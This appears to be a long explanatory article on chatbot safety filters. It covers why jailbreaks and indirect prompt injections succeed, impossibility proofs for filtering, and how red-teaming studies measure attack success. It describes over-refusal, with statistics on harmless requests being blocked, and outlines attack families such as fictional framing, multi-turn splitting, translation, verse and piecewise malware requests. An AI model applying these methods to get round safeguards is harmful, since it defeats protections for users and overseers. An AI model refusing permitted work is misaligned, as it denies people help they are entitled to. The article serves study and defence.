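# Bypassing safety filters in general-purpose chatbots, and how regulators have responded

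## How chatbot safety filters work and what counts as bypassing them

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers requests on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Developers fit these chatbots with safety filters, a term that covers any measure to stop a chatbot giving harmful content, whether trained into the underlying model or placed around it. Some users deliberately get past the filters, while others receive harmful answers without trying. Governments have begun to respond. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose safety duties on consumer chatbots.

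### The path of one message

Filtering is hard in large part because people can send a chatbot the same words for different reasons. For example, a parent, a nursing student, or a person in danger might ask how much of a common painkiller is too much.

In many products, a message first goes to a classifier, a separate automated checker that screens prompts or answers for banned content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that sits in front of the model and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, with a score for each category of harm. The classifier does not act on the verdict itself. The application around it lets the message through, blocks it, asks the user to clarify, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can set different thresholds for the same scores. A prompt classifier often has little more than the wording to go on, so it cannot distinguish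 a nursing student from a person in danger when both ask the same question. If it scores each message alone, it can also miss a harmful aim that a user spreads over many messages.

The product then adds a system prompt, which the user never sees. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines it as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer, usually placed ahead of everything else. A system prompt might tell the model how to handle a sensitive topic, but it helps only with situations its writer foresaw. The model receives it together with the user's words and gives it more weight only because of training, so the prompt doesn't check anything by itself. That training has become quite reliable. In internal tests that OpenAI published in September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra model withstood 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority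 instructions.

The model itself is the next safeguard. In refusal training, a late stage of development, the developer teaches it to decline harmful requests by rewarding the responses the developer wants. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which is spread through its weights (the numbers that determine its output) rather than stored as a list of forbidden topics. The aim is often a partial answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that ChatGPT should discuss violence for historical or educational reasons while leaving out operational detail. The model has more context than a prompt classifier because it normally receives the earlier conversation too. But it cannot check what users say about themselves, such as a claim to be a nurse, which may well be true.

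A further classifier can screen the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a system with several stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on certain topics and passes them to a slower model, which sorts the answer into a category of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If patterns in that activity suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check has run.

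A classifier that screens answers has an advantage over one that screens prompts, because a disguised request may still produce a recognisable answer. Its weakness is that it screens only for certain harms. The two-stage system in the system card covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not, for example, advice that encourages an eating disorder, for which OpenAI relies on refusal training and other safeguards.

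Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as a formula. For a prompt P, the user receives

Filter(LLM(Filter(P))),

where LLM is the language model, the inner filter screens the prompt and the outer one screens the answer. An attack succeeds only if P passes the inner filter, the answer passes the outer one, and a judge finds that what comes out serves the harmful goal. Most earlier studies had tested the model alone. With filters added, at least one of the filters tested could detect nearly every attack technique. That is weaker than it may sound, because a product does not run every filter on the market. One technique, aimed at Meta's Llama-2-7B (a model from 2023), escaped OpenAI's moderation filter 57% of the time and Meta's PromptGuard 2% of the time.

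Engineers call the stacking of layers defence in depth. If two layers each stopped nine harmful requests in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one request in a hundred would get through both. Failures are often related, though, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in November 2025 that skilled attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

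### Checks on the account

The remaining layer checks the user rather than the message, starting with age. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI verified age at sign-up. Each accepted a birthdate or a ticked box. The companies have added age inference. Since January 2026, OpenAI has been introducing a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as account age, hours of use and stated birthdate. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, which an adult can lift with a selfie or an identity document. Meta also infers age. Anthropic admits only adults to Claude and asks for proof of age if it later detects signs that a user is a minor. Google lets parents switch Gemini on for children under 13. These measures depend on how accurate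 the age estimates are, but the companies' disclosures give no error rates.

Account checks also look for patterns of use. OpenAI's rules forbid attempts to circumvent its safeguards, and automated tools flag suspicious accounts for trained staff to review. The staff can ban the account and the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Account checks can catch what the other layers miss, because a series of messages may be worrying even if each one is harmless alone. But they often act only after the user has read the answers, and they have little history to examine for a first-time user.

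The account layer can also change how the model behaves. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers.

### The same model in the app and through the API

Developers connect their own software to a model through its API, which usually has fewer filters than the consumer app. By default, the API has no hidden system prompt and no memory of earlier conversations. Some checks remain, but they differ by company. Steel and colleagues note that Google's API still runs a child-safety classifier, whereas OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that developers can choose to call. Account checks are also weaker. OpenAI can act against an individual end user if the developer attaches an identifier to that person's traffic, but the identifier is optional.

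Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat interface and the API, with personalisation switched off. The API was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. They then added publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the API requests and varied the API's settings, but neither step reliably closed the gap. The results show that a score from one route is a poor guide to the other, but not which route is safer, because the benchmarks covered general ability, social bias and flattery of the user.

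The app and the API sometimes run different models. When the McGill researchers tested ChatGPT in May and June 2026, the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had reached through the API, which is one reason the app's lower failure rate is hard to interpret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies also make many updates silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. API tests are cheap, easy to repeat, and directly relevant to the many outside products built on the same interface, but they provide only indirect evidence of what a teenager encounters in the ChatGPT app.

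### Jailbreaks and what people confuse with them

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, written to make a chatbot produce content its filters are meant to block. NIST similarly defines it as an attack by the system's own user that aims to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. In its system card, OpenAI uses a narrower definition that covers only attacks on refusal training, so its jailbreak scores come from a model without the production classifiers. Xin and colleagues count only attacks that defeat the whole pipeline. The same prompt can therefore count as a successful jailbreak in one study and a failed one in another. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of the current type, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

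A default failure is a harmful answer to a user who made no attempt to get round a filter. The McGill researchers caution that their automated attacker stands in for a determined user with some knowledge of how to overcome resistance, so their results are of little use for judging what happens when someone simply asks. Default failures and jailbreaks call for different remedies. A default failure means that the filter was missing or failed to detect the case, while a jailbreak raises the further question of how much effort it took. They can be hard to tell apart in a transcript, because someone who rewords a refused question may be clarifying it or disguising it, and a user who says a request is for a novel may or may not be writing one.

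Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware without the company's classifiers and account checks. Any refusal training stays in the model, but further training can remove it with very little computing power, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). NIST has a separate term for this, fine-tuning circumvention. Chatting with the stripped model afterwards is not jailbreaking, because there is no filter left to defeat. Better filters on ChatGPT or Claude do not prevent any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models seldom report safeguards against tampering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard or monitor these models.

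In an indirect prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a chatbot that reads it for the user may follow them, for example by sending private data elsewhere. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against 1,810 such attacks for the model's September 2026 release. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a given scenario would work, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks and injections both exploit the way a model processes trusted and untrusted text together, but an injection can cause harm without making the model produce any banned content.

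### What the filters should block

Canada's Bill C-34 lists as harms child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, bullying of children, inducing a child to self-harm, fomenting hatred, inciting violence, and violent extremism or terrorism. Companies add other dangers, mainly help with weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud.

The law treats the kinds of material that filters block differently. Child sexual abuse material is illegal for everyone in most countries, and the McGill researchers left it out of their tests because of its legal status. Many countries also criminalise incitement to violence and the sharing of intimate images without consent, though what counts as an offence varies. Other material, most clearly detailed information about methods of self-harm, is lawful in many places, but companies try to withhold it from users of every age.

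Another category is content that the law allows for adults but not for children, or that companies choose to restrict for children. It includes sexual material and help with buying age-restricted goods. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, OpenAI also sets tighter limits on graphic violence, dangerous challenges and content about eating disorders, and trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play.

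To block material that is illegal for everyone, a filter has to recognise it, but to block material that is unsuitable for children, it must also have the user's correct age. If the system treats a 14-year-old as an adult, the child can receive adult content without a jailbreak, even when every classifier works as designed.

### The cost of refusing too much

The simplest way to stop harmful answers is to refuse more often, but this produces over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it may refuse to answer a nursing student's question about painkillers. Because most requests are harmless, a filter with even a small error rate blocks many of them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful request but also stops 1% of the harmless ones will block about ten harmless requests for every harmful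 one.

Actual systems show the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards for the September 2026 release. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. A high refusal score can therefore overstate how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI says the jailbreak resistance of its smaller GPT-6 Luna may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

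Steel and colleagues argue that the market corrects chatbots that refuse too much but not those that refuse too little. A chatbot that refuses too much loses customers to one that refuses less, whereas users harmed by a chatbot rarely stop using it, and often nobody else hears of the harm. The argument is plausible as an account of competition for customers, but lawsuits and bad publicity also push companies toward stricter filters. Over-refusal can also be a safety problem if someone in distress is flatly refused and stops asking for help.

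### Who tries to get past them

Many people who test a filter are curious about what the chatbot will do. Researchers test filters professionally. Their work is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in the interest of its owner or the public. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had four private organisations try to jailbreak it and told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Ordinary users do not get this feedback.

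Other users mean harm. OpenAI reports that some upload child sexual abuse material and ask ChatGPT to describe it, or try to coax the model into writing sexual stories about minors. The company checks uploads against digital fingerprints of known material, runs a classifier to find new material, and bans the accounts. Criminals also tend to keep trying after a refusal. MIT Sloan ME's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* recounts how Russian-language users asked for coding help piece by piece after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests for malware.

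Definitions of bypassing fit people in distress least well. They may reword a question only because the first answer didn't help, without thinking about the filter. OpenAI notes that in high-risk conversations about self-harm, typically no single message reveals what the user intends, and the danger becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

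## Why filters can be bypassed: arguments and proofs

Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, and developers trained their models to resist each new one. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that this patching could not eliminate jailbreaks, because the weakness comes from how developers train models.

### Competing aims and narrow safety training

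In pretraining, a chatbot's model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a user can word a request so that they conflict. For example, refusing may require the model to break an instruction that looks harmless by itself, or to write something that would rarely come next in ordinary text. Because training rewarded the model for helpfulness as well as safety, such wording can lead it to answer a harmful request. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions that created one such conflict, and the harmful answers stopped.

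The other cause is that safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples than pretraining, which includes many languages, formats and codes. A model can therefore interpret and answer requests in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse harmful ones in that form. In 2023, attacks based on these two causes worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both since replaced.

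A larger model does not automatically fix either problem. The conflict comes from what training rewards, which does not change with size, and a larger model can interpret more forms of input, which safety training must then cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to classifiers too, since a small one may miss a request that the larger model behind it can easily interpret.

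The explanation has lasted, although it is loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failures as still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence that safety training generalises less widely than a model's other abilities. Developers can teach a model which aim should take priority, and GPT-6 Astra's test results on higher-priority instructions suggest they have become good at it. But this training also consists of examples, so it may not cover everything the model understands.

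### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training can also affect mainly the opening of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with and without safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained versions began more than 96% of their responses with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). When the researchers made these versions begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text what usually follows such an opening, so safety training could produce good test scores by teaching little more than the opening.

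The researchers then measured where training had changed the models. For a request x and a harmful answer y, they compared the two versions' predictions for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position k:

D_KL( π_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_untrained(· | x, y_<k) )

Here π is a model's probabilities for the next token, and y_<k is the answer so far. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. So safety training did little to stop an answer that had already started harmfully. As the harmful opening grew longer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than half.

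Ordinary training methods encourage models to concentrate refusals in the first few words of a response. People who write training examples rarely start to help and then refuse. When the model learns from rewards for its own answers, it soon opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing a harmful response. This also helps explain why further training removes refusals from open-weight models so easily, because it mostly has to change the first few words.

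Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This often made models more robust against common attacks. *ShallowDefend*, a paper from October 2026, instead describes a model that first assesses the request and records a decision. That decision governs the answer, so safety no longer depends on a stock opening. The paper still calls safety training in current models shallow, but cites the 2024 work for this. Commercial systems also have checks that do not depend on how an answer opens, such as OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's internal activity while it writes.

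### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a model that refused every harmful message would leave a gap, because a user can assemble forbidden material from permitted answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write the forbidden whole as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a part and S is the way the parts fit together. If the user requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter checks every e but never receives S or w. One of their examples is malicious software whose individual functions all have ordinary uses. The Russian-language users who asked ChatGPT for code piece by piece did much the same. A stricter filter is a poor remedy, since refusing every part that could belong to something harmful means refusing a great deal of ordinary work.

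The paper acknowledges that the user must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. For example, a chatbot can print the letters of the alphabet, which are the parts of any dangerous document, but this helps only someone who already knows the text. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to make and easy to combine, or when the chatbot will also explain how to combine them. A filter that keeps records across conversations can catch some of these cases, but only within one company's service.

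Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check only the answer. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, a user can define a reversible code that pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones. If the model can apply any code the user describes, any permitted text might be an encoded forbidden one, and a filter without the code cannot detect this. Such a filter can be certain to block every forbidden text only if it blocks all text.

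The proof does not cover a filter that also reads the user's instructions. But those instructions can amount to a computer program, and by Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but makers of virus scanners face the same difficulty in practice.

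### A proof about filters weaker than the model

A filter that screens prompts is normally much smaller and faster than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some filters of this kind must fail. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker such that the attacker's prompts draw harmful output from the model, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent prompts.

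The proof hides a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can make quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r, and derives the key to the instruction from

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r again and again, t times, and cannot save time by dividing the work among many computers. The creator knows p and q, and can shrink the exponent first by taking its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). The attacker chooses t so that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

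The locked instruction must also look like an ordinary message. Language models choose words partly at random, so the attacker uses one to write an innocent-looking prompt, replacing the random choices with the locked instruction, which itself looks like random digits. The model in the proof reverses this process, solves the puzzle and carries out the instruction.

All this assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The version above works only if nobody can factor n quickly or find another shortcut through the squaring. Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which may be hard even for quantum computers. Ball and colleagues prove related results from weaker assumptions for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attacker can hide one harmful prompt without any cryptographic assumption.

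The complexity results of autumn 2026 do not undermine the theorem. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution, needs time 2^(cn) for n variables, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), which still grows faster than any polynomial. Ball and colleagues do not assume the hypothesis, and the best factoring methods were already much faster than this. A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, would break the puzzles. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December, according to Computational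 Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Discoveries in cryptography are more relevant. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic's November papers slightly weaken the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Those standards use lattices, so the factoring version of the proof is unaffected. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the National Security Agency still suggested, as a stopgap, 3,072-bit RSA, which depends on factoring being hard. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes the private findings as separate from the published lattice papers, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether they affect time-lock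 puzzles. If they do, the theorem would lose its support, but filters would be no more reliable.

The theorem proves very little about ordinary users, who may simply reword a question without using any cryptography. Its model is contrived, since somebody has to build it to look for hidden puzzles and act on them. The theorem gives no failure rate for any product and has no bearing on default failures. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, whereas a company can train refusals into its own model and monitor its internal activity. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses have often foreshadowed real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical.

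### Three illustrations with hypothetical figures

Filters also fail for a simpler reason: even a good one makes some errors, and chatbots handle an enormous number of messages.

Suppose a filter fails 5% of the time and a user tries 20 times. If the tries are independent, the filter fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Repetition can work because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same request differently. Real tries are rarely independent, however. If the filter always blocks a particular request, repeating it does not help, but a user who learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance of getting past the filter.

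As in the earlier example of defence in depth, two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If both layers miss the same requests, the pair still misses 10%. Narrow safety training pushes the combined miss rate towards 10%, because a request in an unusual form may be unfamiliar to both layers.

Illustration 3 concerns false alarms in a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

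| Conversations per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 499,950 | 99,490,050 | 99,990,000 |

The filter raises about 500,000 false alarms for 9,500 true ones, so fewer than one flagged conversation in 50 is harmful. If a human reviewer could check 200 a day, the company would need about 2,500 reviewers. A second automated check on the flagged conversations, with the same error rates and independent errors, would cut the false alarms to about 2,500 but miss 475 of the 9,500 harmful conversations the first check caught. If either check could block a conversation by itself, the system would miss fewer harmful conversations than a single filter but raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

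### Making attacks expensive

Security engineers would reply that a breakable safeguard is good enough if breaking it takes more time and money than most attackers will spend. Glukhov and colleagues lean this way too. They note that computer security often deals with problems it cannot fully solve, and they recommend established measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Encryption works on the same principle. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, recounts how Stephen Weis used Claude in September 2026 to adapt software that factored an 896-bit RSA number. The job took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, and the 2,048-bit keys in common use are far harder to break.

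The comparison with cryptography makes filters look better than they are. Cryptographers can estimate how much work a longer key adds, but nobody can calculate in advance how much work a jailbreak will take, so developers have to gauge it from the time that expert testers need. That work can also shrink sharply after the first success, because a universal jailbreak that took weeks to find may take only minutes to copy.

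Making filters harder to bypass also doesn't deter everyone equally. A few hours of work would put off most curious teenagers, but not a well-funded criminal group. The extra difficulty doesn't prevent default failures either, such as when a person in crisis asks a plain question and gets a harmful answer without trying to bypass the filter.

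## Laboratory experiments and how they measure success

Theory explains why filters can fail but not how often, so researchers estimate the failure rate of actual chatbots through red-teaming experiments, in which they send a model many harmful requests and count the harmful answers. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the harmful content. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, compared 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys and found that 20 evaluated attacks by this rate alone. The rate depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment.

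### The steps of an experiment

An experiment should start with a harm policy, which states what the model must not produce. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the usage policies of five AI companies and built its benchmark, StrongREJECT, around six categories of content that all five prohibited. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or let the program that scored the answers determine what counted as harmful.

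The researchers then write or borrow a set of test requests. AdvBench, the set that Wan and colleagues found reused most often, contains 520 requests written by a language model, and 24 of them ask for the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that another set, of 160 supposedly harmful requests, includes one for tips on using dating apps. A helpful answer to such a request counts as a successful attack even though the answer is harmless. This helps explain why the models tested on that set "failed" on 31% to 52% of the requests before anyone tried a jailbreak. A good test also includes harmless requests on the same subjects, to measure over-refusal.

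The attacker can be a person or a program. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, describe an automated setup in which one model writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and three other models judge each answer by vote. They used it mainly to study factual errors, but the same setup works for harmful content. Their attacker does not receive the target's answers, so it cannot adapt. In other designs, the attacker receives each refusal and rewords the request, which is closer to what a persistent user does. If the attacker also receives the judges' scores, it may find prompts that produce harmless answers the judges wrongly score as harmful.

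Researchers test a particular version of a model with particular settings, including how random its answers are. They often choose small open-weight models that they can run themselves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, left out commercial models because companies change them without notice and because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

Finally, a judge reads the answers. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. Other judges are classifiers, language models with written scoring instructions, or people. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula for turning the verdicts into a score:

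ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K ]

n is the number of requests, qᵢ is one request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on try t, and K is the number of tries allowed. J is 1 if the judge scores the answer as a success. The bracketed term adds one to the total for each request that succeeds at least once, so a request that gets 99 refusals and one harmful answer counts as a success.

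A researcher can therefore raise the score by allowing more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The same researchers also sent the 160 requests described above, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. That is close to the 88% that an earlier study, using a slightly different judge, reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Some of those successes must come from requests that were harmless to begin with.

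### The families of method

Some jailbreaks give the request a false purpose or a fictional setting, which makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. Others spread the request over several messages, so a classifier that scores each message separately may not block any of them.

Changing the language or form of a request takes it outside the examples that safety training covered. Farrant (2025), in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, reports that Italy's Icaro Lab tested 25 leading models with requests in verse and got unsafe answers 62% of the time on average.

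In automated search, a program writes and tries many inputs and keeps the ones that come closest to working. Some programs look for inputs that make the model likely to begin by agreeing, because some refusals depend on the first few words of the reply. Search can also find weaknesses that no theory predicted. Many jailbreaks combine several methods.

### Known jailbreaks against the whole pipeline

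In December 2025, Xin and colleagues published tests of models and filters working together. They ran ten known jailbreak methods against seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, and five small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen families. Six filters screened the traffic. The researchers used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic.

The study's main finding, that at least one filter could detect nearly every method, is based largely on the results for Meta's PromptGuard and OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter. Each of these two filters let through less than 5% of attempts in most combinations of method and model. The filters differed greatly in what they caught and in how many harmless requests they flagged. The last column of the table covers only one method, which changes the form of the request,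 used against GPT-4o.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Disguised attempts missed (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% | 41% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 13% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 2% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmful request, but its perfect detection rate means little because it also flagged every harmless one. The main finding still holds without PromptGuard, since o3 caught nearly as many harmful requests with far fewer false alarms. GradSafe caught 97% of plain harmful requests and none of the disguised ones, while InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain ones and caught all the disguised ones, so a developer who tested either filter on only one kind of request would badly misjudge it.

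Without any filter, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 71% of the disguised requests, so some of the attempts that got past a filter would have ended in a refusal rather than a successful jailbreak. At most 41% of attempts could have succeeded with OpenAI's moderation API in place, while with GradSafe the maximum stays at 71%.

The best filter, o3, took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample on multi-turn conversations, while LlamaGuard took 0.03 seconds. At 100 million conversations a day, o3 would cost about $1 million a day. Mistaken flags were most common for harmless requests that touched on physical harm. For instance, one filter flagged a request for a poem about the Holocaust.

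The study gives good reason to distrust success rates measured on a model without filters, but it probably overestimates how well filters work. Most of the attacks were designed to defeat refusal training, and the researchers did not let them adapt to each filter. The number of queries was also limited. An attacker who knew which filter a product used could search for wording that passed it.

### Refusal, accuracy and consequence

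Researchers disagree about what the judge should count as a successful attack. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40 and answers 60, but 35 of its answers are wrong, vague or off topic. The attack success rate is 60% if every answer counts, and 25% if only accurate and usable answers do. The higher figure measures how often the model failed to refuse, and the lower one is closer to what a malicious user would gain. A reader who sees 60% in one paper and 25% in another may conclude that the second model is safer, even if the papers differ only in what they counted.

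Early studies mostly counted non-refusals. Souly and colleagues tried in 2024 to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into a less common language, and found that the answers were generally empty or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT benchmark scores an answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that rambles scores no better than a refusal. They checked this against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and the new score by only 0.01.

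They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, which is a reason for the gap. They sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer anything, so any difference in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers rewrote them in the same ways.

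When Souly and colleagues took the best of 37 jailbreak methods for each request, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B all scored at least 0.95 out of 1. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may lose less quality under a jailbreak because they handle unusual languages and formats better.

Measured success still depends heavily on the standard used. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when the judge searched for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers examined 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

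StrongREJECT can count a false answer as a successful jailbreak if it is specific and convincing. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) examined 154 deliberately wrong answers that models had given instead of refusing. A judge using StrongREJECT's criteria accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. The paper's alternative method, which splits an answer into steps, checks each one by web search, and then checks their order, accepted 42.2%. That is still a high error rate, although nobody had separately verified that all 154 answers were wrong.

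Wu and colleagues then rechecked samples of answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successes. They reclassified 22%, 35% and 51% of the sampled answers from three benchmarks as invalid, and none from the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 answers, and the percentages measure how often the new method disagreed with the old labels, which doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. The new method may itself count too many answers as successes. In a follow-up check of the answers in their test sets, only about 60% of the relevant ones contained enough detail to be useful.

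Wu and colleagues say that a model should refuse outright to produce child sexual abuse material, instructions for biological or chemical weapons, or threats against identifiable people. Accuracy is the wrong test for these requests, because any answer other than a refusal is a failure, even if it contains errors. If all 100 requests in the example above were of this kind, the right figure would be 60%.

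Wan and colleagues separate compliance (the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (the output could cause harm). In the November 2026 paper, they varied the standard with the severity of the request. For weapons and hacking, they counted an answer that gave steps even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they required that the text could plausibly do harm, which ruled out obvious jokes. This seems more sensible than one rule for every subject, but it makes results harder to compare unless researchers publish the rule. A simpler improvement would be to report both how often models do not refuse and how often their answers are usable.

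### When the judge is wrong

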